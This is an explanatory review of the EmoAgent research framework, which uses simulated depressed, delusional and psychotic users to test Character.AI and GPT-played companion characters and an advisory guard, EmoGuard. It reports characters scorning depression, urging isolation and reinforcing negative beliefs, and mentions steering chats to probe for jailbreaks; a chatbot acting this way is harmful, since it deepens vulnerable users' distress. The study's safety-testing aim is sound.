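# EmoAgent: testing and reducing mental-health harm from companion chatbots with simulated users

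## What EmoAgent is and how it simulates a vulnerable user

EmoAgent is a research framework for testing whether companion chatbots harm the mental health of vulnerable users, and for reducing that harm. Companion chatbots offer friendship, romance, role-play or emotional support. Many play a named persona, called a "character". Character.AI, a platform that two former Google employees founded in November 2021, hosts a vast number of characters, most of them created by its users.

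Ten researchers, six of them at Princeton University, built EmoAgent. They posted a preprint in April 2025 and presented a revised version that November at EMNLP, a conference on language technology. In *EmoAgent*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) point out that people in distress turn to characters for comfort, though nobody designed the characters for therapy, and that existing safety tests for mental-health chatbots overlook role-play. Exposing depressed people to a cruel character to see whether they got worse would be hard to defend, so the researchers used a language model in place of the person. The framework has two parts. EmoEval simulates the users and measures how their symptom scores change, and EmoGuard monitors a chat and advises the character how to reply.

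Qiu and colleagues open their paper with the suicide of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google. She alleged that his long and intimate exchanges with the platform's chatbots had led to his death, as Harrison Dupré recounts in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Qiu and colleagues date the incident to October 2024, but Sewell died earlier that year. October was the month of the lawsuit, which the parties later settled.

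The case motivated the researchers, but they used none of its details in their simulations. Other families also sued, and in October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the platform will keep running under a new owner.

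### The four steps of a test

In EmoEval, the researchers first create a simulated patient by giving a language model (GPT-4o in the main experiments) a written profile of someone with depression, delusions or psychosis and instructing it to talk and answer as that person would. Before any chat, the simulated patient fills in a symptom questionnaire, which gives the initial score. The researchers set the model's temperature to 0 for the questionnaire, so it picks the most likely answer each time instead of sampling among several. Otherwise, the score could change between two tests largely by chance.

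The simulated patient then chats with the character for ten rounds, starting from a topic that suits the patient's condition. Each patient has eight of these conversations with a given character, and there are three patients per disorder, so each combination of character, dialogue style and disorder is tested in 24 conversations.

The simulated patient then fills in the same questionnaire again, this time with the chat history as part of the input. GPT-4o carries no mood over from the conversation to the test, so the character's effect on the patient exists only as text in the prompt. The final score is the model's estimate of how such a person would answer after such a conversation, whereas a clinic would have a real person's own answers.

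In the last step, the researchers compare the two scores to find the conversations that left the simulated user worse off. GPT-4o, now acting as a psychologist, reads those transcripts and identifies likely causes, such as a harsh tone or encouragement to withdraw from other people. The researchers count how often each cause appears for each character, and EmoGuard later uses the same analysis.

In the main experiments, the same model, GPT-4o, plays the patient, answers the questionnaires and explains the results. Qiu and colleagues partly addressed this reliance on one model in the EMNLP version by repeating the depression tests with Claude 3 Haiku, which is from a different company.

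### Where the patients come from

Each patient's profile is a cognitive model of the kind used in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking therapy that works on the link between people's beliefs, their thoughts in the moment, and how they then feel and act. Therapists map this model on a standard eight-part form called the Cognitive Conceptualization Diagram.

An invented case shows how they connect. A woman's father left when she was small (relevant history). She believes she is bound to be abandoned (core belief) and must therefore never ask anything of anyone (intermediate belief), and she copes by keeping people at a distance (coping strategy). One evening a friend cancels dinner (situation). The woman thinks, "She's tired of me" (automatic thought), feels hurt (emotion) and stops answering messages (behaviour).

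Including a diagram like this in the prompt gives the simulated patient specific vulnerabilities. If a character tells this woman to face her troubles alone, the reply confirms the belief that harms her. A patient prompted only with "you are depressed" would have no belief that specific for a reply to confirm.

EmoEval takes its profiles and prompting method from *Patient-Ψ* (Wang, Milani and colleagues, 2024), a simulated patient for trainee therapists to practise on. To create the profiles, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo summarise transcripts of therapy sessions from Alexander Street, a subscription database. Two clinical psychologists then wrote 106 fictional cases inspired by the summaries, each with a cognitive model. The simulated patient is prompted to hesitate and pause like a real one, to reveal deeper worries only gradually and never to mention its cognitive model.

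The profiles mostly cover ordinary problems that people bring to CBT. Most of the situations involve family, work or relationships, and the most common emotions are anxiety and sadness. One of the 19 core beliefs in the textbook list that the psychologists worked from, "I don't deserve to live", appears in none of the 106 profiles. This is a notable gap because the EmoAgent paper's opening example is a suicide.

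Clinicians rated the simulation favourably. Twenty mental-health practitioners each played the therapist in two sessions with PATIENT-Ψ and two with plain GPT-4, which had only a general description of a depressed or anxious patient. They rated which came closer to real patients on a scale from −2 (GPT-4 much better) to 2 (PATIENT-Ψ much better), and the average was 1.3. Plain GPT-4 was too forthcoming, and one practitioner described a session with it as "almost like doing therapy with a therapist". The practitioners also judged 97% of the PATIENT-Ψ patients at least moderately accurate to their profiles. The advantage over GPT-4 was smallest, at 0.6, for distorted thinking, which the diagram is meant to supply.

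Wang and colleagues also tried language models as raters. The practitioners had given PATIENT-Ψ an average of 4.1 out of 5 for resemblance to real patients, but GPT-4 gave it 3.5 and Llama 3 70B gave it 3.1. GPT-4 gave its highest scores to the plain GPT-4 patient, which the practitioners had found less convincing. EmoEval uses GPT-4o, a later model from the same family, to estimate how a patient would feel. GPT-4o may judge better, but no clinician checks its estimates.

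Qiu and colleagues describe the approach as "proven to achieve high fidelity", which overstates the evidence. The practitioners met the simulated patients in therapy sessions, and a patient who sounds realistic to a therapist may not sound realistic when talking to a malevolent demon, one of the characters in the EmoAgent experiments. The practitioners also judged how the patients talked but not whether their symptoms rose or fell believably during a chat, even though EmoEval's scores depend on this.

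The patients also differ from the ones practitioners saw in the earlier study, because Qiu and colleagues added psychiatric symptoms and a medical history to each profile, based on patterns in published case studies. This may matter little for depression, since the original profiles already include similar material. It matters more for delusion and psychosis, because only two of the 106 original profiles even list suspicion among the patient's emotions.

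### The Dialog Manager

Two language models chatting on their own can start to repeat themselves, so EmoEval includes a third program, the Dialog Manager, to change the topic. It lets each topic run for three rounds, then checks after each further message from the patient whether the topic is exhausted. If so, it gives the patient a new one from a prepared list.

Qiu and colleagues also use the Dialog Manager to steer the chat towards ethically sensitive topics and probe for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a chatbot to break its own rules of conduct. In their example, a patient has begun to wake up more easily but still struggles with motivation. Without the Dialog Manager, the conversation stays on small steps, and the gruff character ends up praising each small victory. When the Dialog Manager gives the patient a new topic, "Accepting depression as an illness", the character responds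 with scorn for "pathetic humans and their fragile minds".

An EmoEval conversation is therefore partly a stress test. That is a sensible way to look for faults, since a character's contempt for depression will not surface if depression never comes up. But it changes what the results mean. A crash test shows how a car fares in a collision, and nobody reads it as the number of collisions per thousand miles. In the same way, if a third of EmoEval conversations end with a worse score, it does not follow that a third of ordinary chats with that character would. Real users choose their own topics, and no program pushes them towards the painful ones. (Some of them will go there unprompted, of course, and may stay far longer than ten rounds.)

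### Three clinical scales outside the clinic

EmoEval uses one questionnaire for each of three disorders. As Qiu and colleagues say, all three questionnaires are clinically validated, but that validation applies to human patients under particular conditions, which the simulation changes.

The PHQ-9, for depression, has nine items on problems such as low mood, poor sleep and lack of energy. For each, people report how often it has bothered them over the past two weeks: not at all (0 points), several days (1), more than half the days (2) or nearly every day (3). The total runs from 0 to 27. In EmoEval, the simulated patient takes the test a second time after a ten-round chat, in which the character takes three to five seconds per response on average. If a real patient took the PHQ-9 twice within an hour, both tests would cover almost exactly the same two weeks, and an unkind conversation in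 between wouldn't change how many nights the patient had slept badly. When a simulated patient's score rises, its answers about the past two weeks have in effect changed because of the last few minutes. The rise may still be a usable signal of how bleak the conversation was, but doctors use the same form to measure something different.

EmoAgent measures delusions with the Peters et al. Delusions Inventory (PDI-21). Its 21 items cover unusual beliefs and perceptions, and the person also rates how distressing each belief is, how much it preoccupies them and how firmly they hold it. People fill it in themselves, so the format works fairly well in simulation, though here too a model is estimating someone else's convictions.

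EmoEval departs furthest from normal use with the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), which measures psychosis. The scale covers positive symptoms such as hallucinations, negative symptoms such as emotional withdrawal, and general psychopathology. A trained clinician normally scores it after an interview, because patients may not recognise that they are hallucinating or notice that they have withdrawn emotionally. In the preprint, Qiu and colleagues say they adapted the scale to a self-report format so that the simulated patient could answer it. The EMNLP version omits this statement, but the simulated patient still assesses itself. Neither version reports a check of the adapted scale against clinicians' ratings, so PANSS scores from EmoEval are best compared only with each other.

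### When a conversation counts as harmful

The main outcome measure is the deterioration rate. For one character, one dialogue style and one disorder, it is

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left(S_i^{\text{final}} > S_i^{\text{initial}}\right)$$

where N is the number of conversations, and the two S terms are the questionnaire scores after and before conversation i. The symbol 𝟙 stands for a function that equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is not. R is thus the share of conversations after which the score was higher than before, by any amount.

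R counts a rise of one point the same as a rise of ten, and improvements in some conversations don't offset rises in others. If half the conversations raised the score by one point and the other half lowered it by five, R would be 50%, even though the patients improved on average. A harmless character may also score above zero, because the second test's input includes a long transcript that the first test's did not, and almost any added text can raise or lower an answer by a point. Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the randomness in how the model picks its answers, but it doesn't remove this effect.

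For depression, Qiu and colleagues also use a stricter measure, counting a rise of five or more points on the PHQ-9 as clinically important. They take this threshold, the smallest change that is meaningful for an individual patient, from a 2004 study by Bernd Löwe and colleagues on monitoring depression treatment. They apply no clinical threshold to the PDI-21 or the PANSS, so the results for delusion and psychosis cannot distinguish slight from serious worsening in the same way.

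The two measures can give very different results for the same conversations. A sample patient in the EMNLP version scores 11 on the PHQ-9. Suppose that this is the score before a conversation, and that afterwards the model changes one answer from "several days" to "more than half the days", which raises the total to 12. Any score from 12 to 15 would count as a deterioration, and a score of 16 or above would also count as clinically important worsening. If all 24 conversations with a character took this patient from 11 to 12, the deterioration rate would be 100% and the rate of clinically important worsening would be zero.

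## What happened when simulated patients talked to popular characters

In March 2025, Qiu and colleagues ran EmoEval on four Character.AI characters, each with more than five million recorded interactions. Possessive Demon is a human unknowingly controlled by a malevolent demon. Joker is chaotic and treats life as a game. Sukuna, a villain from the manga series *Jujutsu Kaisen*, is cruel and arrogant. Alex Volkov, from a romance novel, is a domineering and manipulative chief executive. None of the four is kind, so the results are a poor guide to the gentler characters that a distressed person might prefer.

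The researchers tested each character in two of the platform's dialogue styles. Meow favours quick, witty replies, and Roar combines speed with more strategic reasoning. The table shows the deterioration rate, in per cent, for each character, style and disorder. Each cell covers 24 conversations.

| Style | Disorder | Possessive Demon | Joker | Sukuna | Alex Volkov | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
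| Meow | Depression | 29.2 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 34.4 |
| Meow | Delusion | 100.0 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 75.0 | 91.7 |
| Meow | Psychosis | 33.3 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 41.7 | 47.9 |
| Roar | Depression | 20.8 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 100.0 | 44.8 |
| Roar | Delusion | 95.8 | 100.0 | 91.7 | 91.7 | 94.8 |
| Roar | Psychosis | 29.2 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 45.8 | 39.6 |

The delusion rates are far above the rest. For depression, seven of the eight cells lie between 21% and 50%. In the eighth, Alex in Roar, all 24 conversations ended with a higher score. In a sample exchange, Alex tells a patient to find someone else "to beg favours from". When the patient apologises and says they had only hoped for some direction, he replies that he is "not in the business of handouts".

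Qiu and colleagues conclude that symptom scores rise more often with Roar than with Meow, particularly for depression and delusion. For depression, Alex accounts for the whole difference; without him, the rate is 26% in Roar and 35% in Meow. For delusion, the styles differ by three conversations out of 96 each, although large rises were somewhat more common in Roar. For psychosis, Meow has the higher rate. The table therefore gives little reason to think that Roar is more harmful in general.

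### Reading the 34.4% figure

In their abstract, Qiu and colleagues report deterioration "in more than 34.4% of the simulations". This is the average for depression in Meow, the lowest of the six averages in the table, which go up to 94.8%. The figure is fair as a minimum, but most readers will take it for the overall rate. Every cell has the same number of conversations, so the overall rate is the average of the six, about 59%, or 339 of 576 conversations. Leaving out delusion lowers it to 42%.

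So the headline understates how often scores rose. It can still exaggerate the harm, because even a one-point rise counts as deterioration.

The number of conversations is a little uncertain. The design implies 576 (24 cells of 24 conversations each), and later runs with a different user model should have raised the total well above that. But in an appendix, the researchers estimate from their logs that they held about 400 on the platform. Every percentage in the table matches a whole number of conversations out of 24, so the mistake is more likely to be in the estimate than in the rates.

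### How far the scores rose

For depression, clinically important worsening (a rise of five points or more) was much rarer than deterioration. In Meow, it followed 8.3% of conversations with Possessive Demon, 4.2% of those with Sukuna and none of those with Alex. In Roar, the figures were 4.2%, 8.3% and 29.2% respectively. Qiu and colleagues leave Joker out of this comparison, but they report that 10.4% of all Roar conversations about depression, or ten conversations, led to a rise of this size. The other three characters account for all ten, so Joker's figure in Roar must be zero.

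Alex in Roar is again the extreme case. All 24 of his conversations raised the depression score, seven of them by five points or more. Across Roar, 43 conversations raised the score, 20 of them by only one or two points.

The rises in delusion scores were mostly small too. About 15% of Meow conversations and 23% of Roar conversations raised the PDI-21 score by 5 to 11 points, the highest range reported. Most of the other conversations raised it by 1 to 4 points. On the PANSS, 11.5% of Roar conversations led to a rise of 3 or 4 points, which is slight given that the standard version of the scale runs from 30 to 210.

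Qiu and colleagues also don't report how many patients improved. They combine "no change" and "improvement" into one category, which covers 66% of the depression conversations in Meow and 55% in Roar. They show that the scores spread upwards after the chats, but they give no average change. A reader can't tell from the rates whether the depressed patients were worse off on balance.

The samples are also small. Seven conversations out of 24 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 49%, and that range assumes the conversations were independent. They came from only three patients, and the researchers don't break the results down by patient, so one unusually sensitive patient could have supplied most of the seven. The difference between 4.2% and 8.3% is one conversation, which is too small a difference to rank characters by.

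### The causes that GPT-4o named

The cause that GPT-4o, acting as psychologist, listed most often was encouragement to withdraw from other people and face problems alone, which averaged about 28 mentions per character. The next most common causes were reinforcement of the patient's negative beliefs (about 26), lack of empathy (23), a harsh or extreme tone (19) and lack of constructive guidance (17).

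The list is plausible, and the first two causes fit well with the cognitive models used to simulate the patients. But the analysis can't show that these features caused the rises, because GPT-4o analyzed only the conversations that went badly. Sukuna was presumably just as cruel in the 12 Meow conversations that did not raise a patient's depression score. Linking a feature to harm would require showing that it was more common in the conversations that made patients worse than in those that didn't.

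Another reason lack of empathy and lack of guidance are weak explanations is that both describe what a conversation didn't contain. A pleasant chat about football wouldn't contain much coping advice either.

### Claude 3 Haiku as the patient

Qiu and colleagues ran two checks with Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, to see whether quirks of GPT-4o had produced the results. They concluded that their findings do not depend on a particular model family.

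In the first check, both models filled in the PHQ-9 for 50 patient profiles. The average totals were almost the same, 17.02 for GPT-4o and 17.12 for Haiku. Some larger differences on individual items cancelled out. For example, GPT-4o's patients reported more tiredness, while Haiku's reported more thoughts of death or self-harm. For one randomly chosen patient, the two models gave identical answers to all nine items.

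This is decent evidence that the models agree on how depressed the patients are at a given moment, but it is no evidence that they agree on how much a conversation changes that, which is what EmoEval measures. Two models could rate a patient as equally depressed before a conversation and still differ in their ratings afterward.

In the second check, which is directly relevant to change, the researchers repeated the depression experiment with Haiku as the user model. The results below are in per cent.

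| Style | Character | Any rise, GPT-4o | Any rise, Haiku | Five points or more, GPT-4o | Five points or more, Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meow | Possessive Demon | 29.2 | 83.3 | 8.3 | 41.7 |
| Meow | Joker | 25.0 | 89.5 | not given | 21.1 |
| Meow | Sukuna | 50.0 | 83.3 | 4.2 | 54.2 |
| Meow | Alex Volkov | 33.3 | 95.8 | 0.0 | 45.8 |
| Roar | Possessive Demon | 20.8 | 79.2 | 4.2 | 29.2 |
| Roar | Joker | 25.0 | 70.8 | 0.0 | 29.2 |
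| Roar | Sukuna | 33.3 | 83.3 | 8.3 | 45.8 |
| Roar | Alex Volkov | 100.0 | 95.8 | 29.2 | 50.0 |

(Qiu and colleagues caption Haiku's "any rise" figures as average depression test scores. They can't be scores, since the PHQ-9 stops at 27 and the lowest of them is 70.8. The text treats them as deterioration rates, and they match whole numbers of conversations out of 24. Joker in Meow is the exception, where both Haiku figures fit 19 conversations.)

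With Haiku as the patient, the average deterioration rate for depression rose from 34% to 88% in Meow and from 45% to 82% in Roar. Clinically important worsening in Roar rose from about 10% of conversations to 39%. Patients got worse with both models, but the rates differ too much to tell how often these characters would make a depressed user worse.

In Roar, the characters' ranking was partly the same whether GPT-4o or Haiku played the patient. Alex had the highest rate of clinically important worsening with both models, and Sukuna had the second highest. In Meow, the rankings differed. Alex was the only one of the three reported characters with no clinically important worsening when GPT-4o played the patient, but his rate was 46% with Haiku. The gap between his two styles, the most striking result of the main experiment, therefore nearly disappeared with Haiku. The average deterioration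 rate across characters was higher in Roar for GPT-4o's patients but higher in Meow for Haiku's. If Character.AI had used that average to decide which style to withdraw, its choice would have depended on the user model.

The difference may have arisen because Haiku wrote messages that drew harsher replies from the characters, or because it reacted more strongly to similar replies when it filled in the questionnaire. Haiku did both jobs, so we can't separate the two explanations from these results. Having each model score the other's transcripts would be a simple way to find out. The characters may also have changed between the experiments, since the Haiku runs first appear in the November version of the paper.

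### Characters played by GPT models

In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues changed the model behind the characters. They wrote prompts based on popular Character.AI personas and had GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini play them at a temperature of 1.2, which makes the replies more varied. Sukuna and Alex Volkov appeared again, along with Awakened AI, Skin Walker and Tomioka Giyu, a taciturn swordsman from the manga series *Demon Slayer*. Here are the average deterioration rates, in per cent, beside those from Character.AI.

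| Model behind the character | Depression | Delusion | Psychosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, Meow | 34.4 | 91.7 | 47.9 |
| Character.AI, Roar | 44.8 | 94.8 | 39.6 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5 | 58.3 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.3 | 59.2 | 64.2 |

The GPT characters have higher rates than Character.AI's for depression and psychosis, but much lower rates for delusion. Some of this difference arises because the two sets contain different characters. The results still suggest that the problem isn't limited to one company's platform, since a general-purpose model with a short persona prompt also left many simulated patients with higher scores.

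The rates for individual characters are harder to interpret. With GPT-4o, Tomioka Giyu, one of the heroes of his series, had the highest delusion rate, at 79.2%. Awakened AI, which sounds much more likely to feed a delusion, reached 54.2%, and Skin Walker 41.7%. Giyu may have some harmful trait that isn't obvious from the persona. But each rate is based on 24 conversations, so chance could explain part of the spread, and so could a questionnaire that tends to give higher scores after any long conversation.

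### The missing comparisons

Qiu and colleagues report no baseline that could rule out that last explanation. They didn't have the patients talk to a harmless chatbot, send a healthy simulated user to the same characters, or repeat the questionnaire without a chat in between.

Repeating the questionnaire without a chat in between would show how much the answers vary on their own, even at temperature 0. Testing a harmless chatbot would show how much they change after ten rounds of ordinary conversation. If Sukuna raised depression scores in half of conversations and a gardening chatbot did so in 45%, little of the effect could be attributed to Sukuna. Simulating a healthy user would show whether the characters are especially bad for vulnerable people or whether scores rise for everyone who talks to them. A later framework, SIM-VAIL, includes healthy users for comparison.

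Rates above 50% are hard to interpret without a baseline. If scores rose and fell at random and seldom stayed the same, about half of all conversations would end with a higher score. The averages for the GPT characters, from 52.5% to 64.2%, are not far above that.

The gap matters most for delusion, where every Character.AI deterioration rate is between 75% and 100%. Rates this high could mean that the characters are very harmful or that the test registers deterioration after almost any conversation, and the table can't distinguish between the two. The second explanation is a particular concern because one PDI-21 item is about whether people are sometimes not what they seem. A simulated patient who has just spent ten rounds talking to a demon in a human body has a new reason to agree, and the prompt includes the transcript. The higher score would then reflect the plot of the role-play more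 than any change in the patient's grasp of reality.

The delusion score probably does depend on what the character writes. If almost any role-play were enough to raise it, the GPT characters should also have raised it nearly every time, unless they were actively calming the patients. They raised it in fewer than 60% of conversations. The gap also holds for Sukuna and Alex, the two personas that appear in both experiments. They raised the score in 75% to 96% of conversations on Character.AI, and in 50% to 67% when a GPT model played them. Character.AI's versions were therefore probably worse for simulated patients with delusions, but the comparison can't show how much of the 50% to 67% a harmless chatbot would also produce.

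### A snapshot of a changing platform

These results describe Character.AI in early 2025. Since 25 November 2025, users under 18 have had no access to open-ended chats with its characters, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

The company has also been phasing out both of the tested styles. PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, reported that the company retired Roar in late April 2026, when it made a model called PipSqueak 2 the default for free accounts. The company moved Meow to a menu of older styles and planned to retire it around 8 May. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’* confirms that PipSqueak 2 replaced several older models and adds that the platform introduced new content filters. Anyone repeating the experiment now could find characters with the same names, but a different model would probably write their replies.

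## How EmoGuard intervenes and what its trial showed

After every three turns of a chat, EmoGuard reads the conversation and sends the character advice on how to continue. The user sees only the character's next reply, not the advice.

Three modules read the chat. The Emotion Watcher looks for distress or frustration in the user's messages, and the Thought Refiner looks for contradictions, biases and flawed assumptions in the user's thinking. The Dialog Guide suggests how the character could respond constructively. A fourth module, the Manager, combines their output into brief advice that should still suit the character's personality.

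EmoGuard can first give advice after the third round, so the first three replies of every conversation are unguarded. In a ten-round test, it can advise again after rounds six and nine, and the last advice can affect only the tenth reply. EmoGuard also cannot block a message, show the user a helpline or alert a human, and it works only if the character follows its advice. Qiu and colleagues accept that a real deployment would need expert oversight and emergency safeguards.

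### A politer Alex Volkov

The paper's example compares Alex Volkov's reply under EmoGuard with the exchange in which he scorns a patient who had hoped for some direction. EmoGuard advises him to use a calm and slightly less detached tone, make a point about the power found in close relationships, and steer the conversation towards balancing personal power with those relationships. Alex then concedes that moments of weakness can be hard to overcome. He says everyone feels vulnerable at times, "but only the weak let it control them", and tells the patient to rise above these feelings.

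The intervention removed the insults, and Qiu and colleagues conclude that it removed harmful phrasing. But a depressed person whose feelings control much of their day could easily conclude that Alex has called them weak. The printed reply also leaves out the advice about close relationships and urges the patient to rely on their own strength. This is close to encouraging people to face problems alone, the most common cause of harm on GPT-4o's list. *From Pattern Recognizers to Personalized Companions* (2026), a survey of language models in mental health, warns of replies like this, which look safe but fail in a clinical context.

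The guarded and unguarded replies also seem to answer different patient messages, which may explain some of the contrast between them. Sending Alex the same message with and without EmoGuard would have been a fairer demonstration.

This one example is also the only evidence that EmoGuard preserves a character's identity. Nobody rated whether the guarded characters still resembled themselves or whether users would still enjoy talking to them. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) measures one such side effect by comparing chatbots with a safety architecture switched on and off, and scoring rapport as well as safety failures. In one set of its results, the architecture roughly doubled the odds of a higher rapport score, so a guard need not make a chatbot colder, though this doesn't show whether it would make a villain dull.

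### Training that rewrites instructions

Qiu and colleagues improve EmoGuard through what they call iterative training, which changes the written profiles used to instruct the Emotion Watcher, Thought Refiner and Dialog Guide. The models' weights, the internal numbers that training normally adjusts, stay the same.

A training round starts once all the simulated patients have discussed all their topics. The researchers select the conversations in which a patient's score rose sharply, which in the Character.AI trial meant by three or more points on the PHQ-9. The model that acts as psychologist in EmoEval then extracts likely causes of the rise from these conversations. The system merges these causes with all earlier versions of the profiles, so new lessons add to old ones. For example, if a character kept telling patients that needing help is shameful, the Dialog Guide's next profile might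 include an instruction to steer characters away from that idea.

This approach works with characters on Character.AI, whose underlying model outsiders can't retrain, and a clinician could in principle read the profiles and correct them. But the lessons are only as reliable as the psychologist model's guesses about causes, which are based solely on the conversations that went badly.

### The trial on Character.AI

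The researchers chose two settings for the trial, Alex in Roar and Possessive Demon in Meow, which both had relatively high rates of clinically important worsening in the main experiment. They measured only depression, although delusion scores had risen far more often.

With its default profiles, EmoGuard reduced clinically important worsening from 9.4% to zero for Alex and from 4.2% to zero for the Demon. It also made smaller score increases less common. After one round of training, increases of more than three points in the Alex setting fell from 8.3% to zero.

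The 8.3% makes the first result for Alex less impressive. No score rose by five or more points with the default guard, so these rises must have been exactly four points, one short of the clinical threshold. In some conversations, the default guard may have done little more than reduce the increase from just above the threshold to just below it.

Qiu and colleagues don't state how many conversations the trial included, and that number affects how much the zeros mean. The main experiment had 24 per setting, but no whole number of conversations out of 24 gives 9.4%. Three out of 32 or nine out of 96 would. If all the Alex runs were the same size, 96 is the smallest number that fits both 9.4% and 8.3%.

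A fall from three cases to none could easily be chance, but a fall from nine to none would be hard to explain that way, at least if the conversations were independent. For the Demon, 4.2% might be a single conversation out of 24. With no cases in 24 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 12%, and with none in 96, about 3%.

### Sukuna, with and without each module

The researchers also tested EmoGuard on Sukuna as played by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, for all three disorders. Here they counted any rise in score and allowed up to two rounds of training. The default guard helped moderately, but Qiu and colleagues say substantial risks remained. After training, the overall reduction was more than half in every case.

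In the earlier test without a guard, psychosis scores rose in 70.8% of conversations with the GPT-4o version of Sukuna. Cutting that rate by just over half would still leave higher scores in about one conversation in three.

The result partly makes up for the lack of a harmless chatbot for comparison in the main experiment. Advising the character lowered the scores, which would have been unlikely if a long transcript alone were enough to raise them. At least part of the rise must therefore depend on what the character writes.

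To see which modules mattered, the researchers returned to Sukuna on Character.AI, in Meow and with the default profiles, and switched off one module at a time. They report these rates of clinically important worsening for depression:

| Condition | Rate (%) | Conversations, if out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| No EmoGuard | 33.3 | 8 |
| Without "Dialog Manager" | 20.8 | 5 |
| Without Emotion Watcher | 8.3 | 2 |
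| Without Thought Refiner | 4.2 | 1 |
| Complete EmoGuard | 0.0 | 0 |

The name "Dialog Manager" here is apparently a mistake for "Dialog Guide". The actual Dialog Manager is part of EmoEval and changes the simulated patient's topics, so removing it would change the test but not EmoGuard.

If the label is a mistake, the Dialog Guide contributed most. This makes sense because it suggests what the character should do, while the other two modules mostly describe the user's state. But the numbers are too small to rank the Emotion Watcher and the Thought Refiner, whose results differ by only one conversation. The clearest result is that cases fell from eight to none with the whole system.

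Qiu and colleagues didn't compare EmoGuard with a single fixed instruction, such as a reminder every three turns to be kind and to encourage contact with other people. Almost any gentle advice might therefore have worked as well, with little need for separate modules.

In *Structure Matters*, Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison of this kind on a therapy chatbot. They randomly assigned 66 Farsi speakers to one of three versions for eight days, including one that divided the work among several agents and one that gave the same prompts to a single agent. Users rated the multi-agent version as more natural than the single-agent version (4.0 out of 5, against 3.0), but the differences in trust and empathy were not statistically significant.

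### Starting rates that don't match

The researchers tested EmoGuard in three Character.AI settings. For each setting, the paper gives two different rates of clinically important worsening of depression without EmoGuard. The table compares these rates in per cent.

| Character and style | Main experiment | EmoGuard experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Volkov, Roar | 29.2 | 9.4 |
| Possessive Demon, Meow | 8.3 | 4.2 |
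| Sukuna, Meow | 4.2 | 33.3 |

Qiu and colleagues don't explain the differences. Alex's rate fell by about 20 percentage points between experiments without a guard, twice the drop attributed to EmoGuard in the trial.

Some of this drop is expected, because the researchers picked Alex and the Demon for their high rates. A high rate in a small sample is often partly luck, so a repeat tends to come out lower. Comparing guarded conversations with the old 29.2% would have made EmoGuard look far better than it is. The researchers avoided this by using the lower rates as their baseline.

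Selection can't explain the rise in Sukuna's rate from one conversation in 24 to the equivalent of eight in 24, or 33.3%. Character.AI may have changed its model between the two measurements, or the researchers may have used different patients. A labelling error is also possible, since 33.3% matches the share of Sukuna's Roar conversations that raised the depression score by any amount in the main experiment.

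The guarded and unguarded runs within one experiment can still be compared fairly if they used the same patients at about the same time. The paper doesn't say whether they did. If an unguarded rate can move from 4% to 33% for unknown reasons, a fall from 9% to zero needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

### Practising on the test

The researchers trained EmoGuard on conversations with simulated patients and then tested it on the same kind of patient. They do not report testing it on patients whose conversations were left out of training, so EmoGuard may have learned what upsets these particular patients rather than how to protect patients more generally.

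The default profiles avoid part of this problem because they had not gone through a training round. But they aren't fully independent, since the researchers designed the modules around common causes of deterioration in chats.

More fundamentally, GPT-4o both identifies the causes of harm and answers the questionnaires used for scoring. A guard shaped by its judgements may become good at producing conversations that GPT-4o treats as comforting, which would lower the scores whether or not a person would feel better.

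Testing EmoGuard on new patients played by another model would be an easy first check. The researchers had already used Claude 3 Haiku to play patients, and those patients' depression scores rose much more often than those of patients played by GPT-4o, but they didn't repeat the EmoGuard trial with Haiku.

Tests of another safety system show why simulated users should be varied. *SLIP & ETHICS* (Kim, 2026) describes software that reads entries in a Korean journaling app and can respond with a gentle check-in or with crisis resources. Kim tested it on both real and invented diaries. It correctly left a healthy, excited writer alone, and it gave its strongest response to half the entries of a writer in crisis. But it did nothing for eight days in a row while another invented writer slept two to four hours a night, spent heavily and stopped taking medication. That writer sounded cheerful, and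 the system rated the mood as positive.

EmoGuard's Emotion Watcher could have a similar weakness, because it looks for distress and someone with a delusion may feel wonderful. Qiu and colleagues don't report how often the modules assess a user correctly. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) gives an estimate for a comparable tool, SHIELD, a language model that monitors companion chatbots for problems such as manipulation and encouragement of isolation. SHIELD caught 59% of the problem cases and correctly passed 95% of the others.

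### What people have tested so far

Qiu and colleagues say they tested EmoGuard in simulation to avoid the ethical concerns of involving real people. They call for user studies and clinical validation in future work, and say any public or clinical use would need a new ethics review.

The concern is serious, because a controlled trial would normally require some vulnerable people to talk to Alex without protection. But researchers could still run other human studies, starting with healthy adults or asking clinicians to rate guarded and unguarded transcripts without knowing which is which. Relying on simulation is also common in the field. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited* cites a review of 60 studies of ChatGPT in mental health, 83% of which had no human participants.

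No published study appears to have tested EmoGuard with real users. Kim's system ran in a live app, but with only ten users and no control group, and none of the 36 entries for which the interventions were active triggered the strongest response. Two studies of therapy chatbots come closer to testing EmoGuard's basic idea, which is to have a second system guide the chatbot.

*Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes the smaller study, in which 65 students each had a 30-minute session with a chatbot. A background model followed the conversation and signaled when the chatbot should move to the next phase. The chatbot met the usual threshold for competent therapy in 30 of the 65 sessions. Every student used the version with the background model, so the study could not measure that model's effect. The researchers also excluded students with severe distress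 or a diagnosed disorder, the group that EmoGuard is meant to protect.

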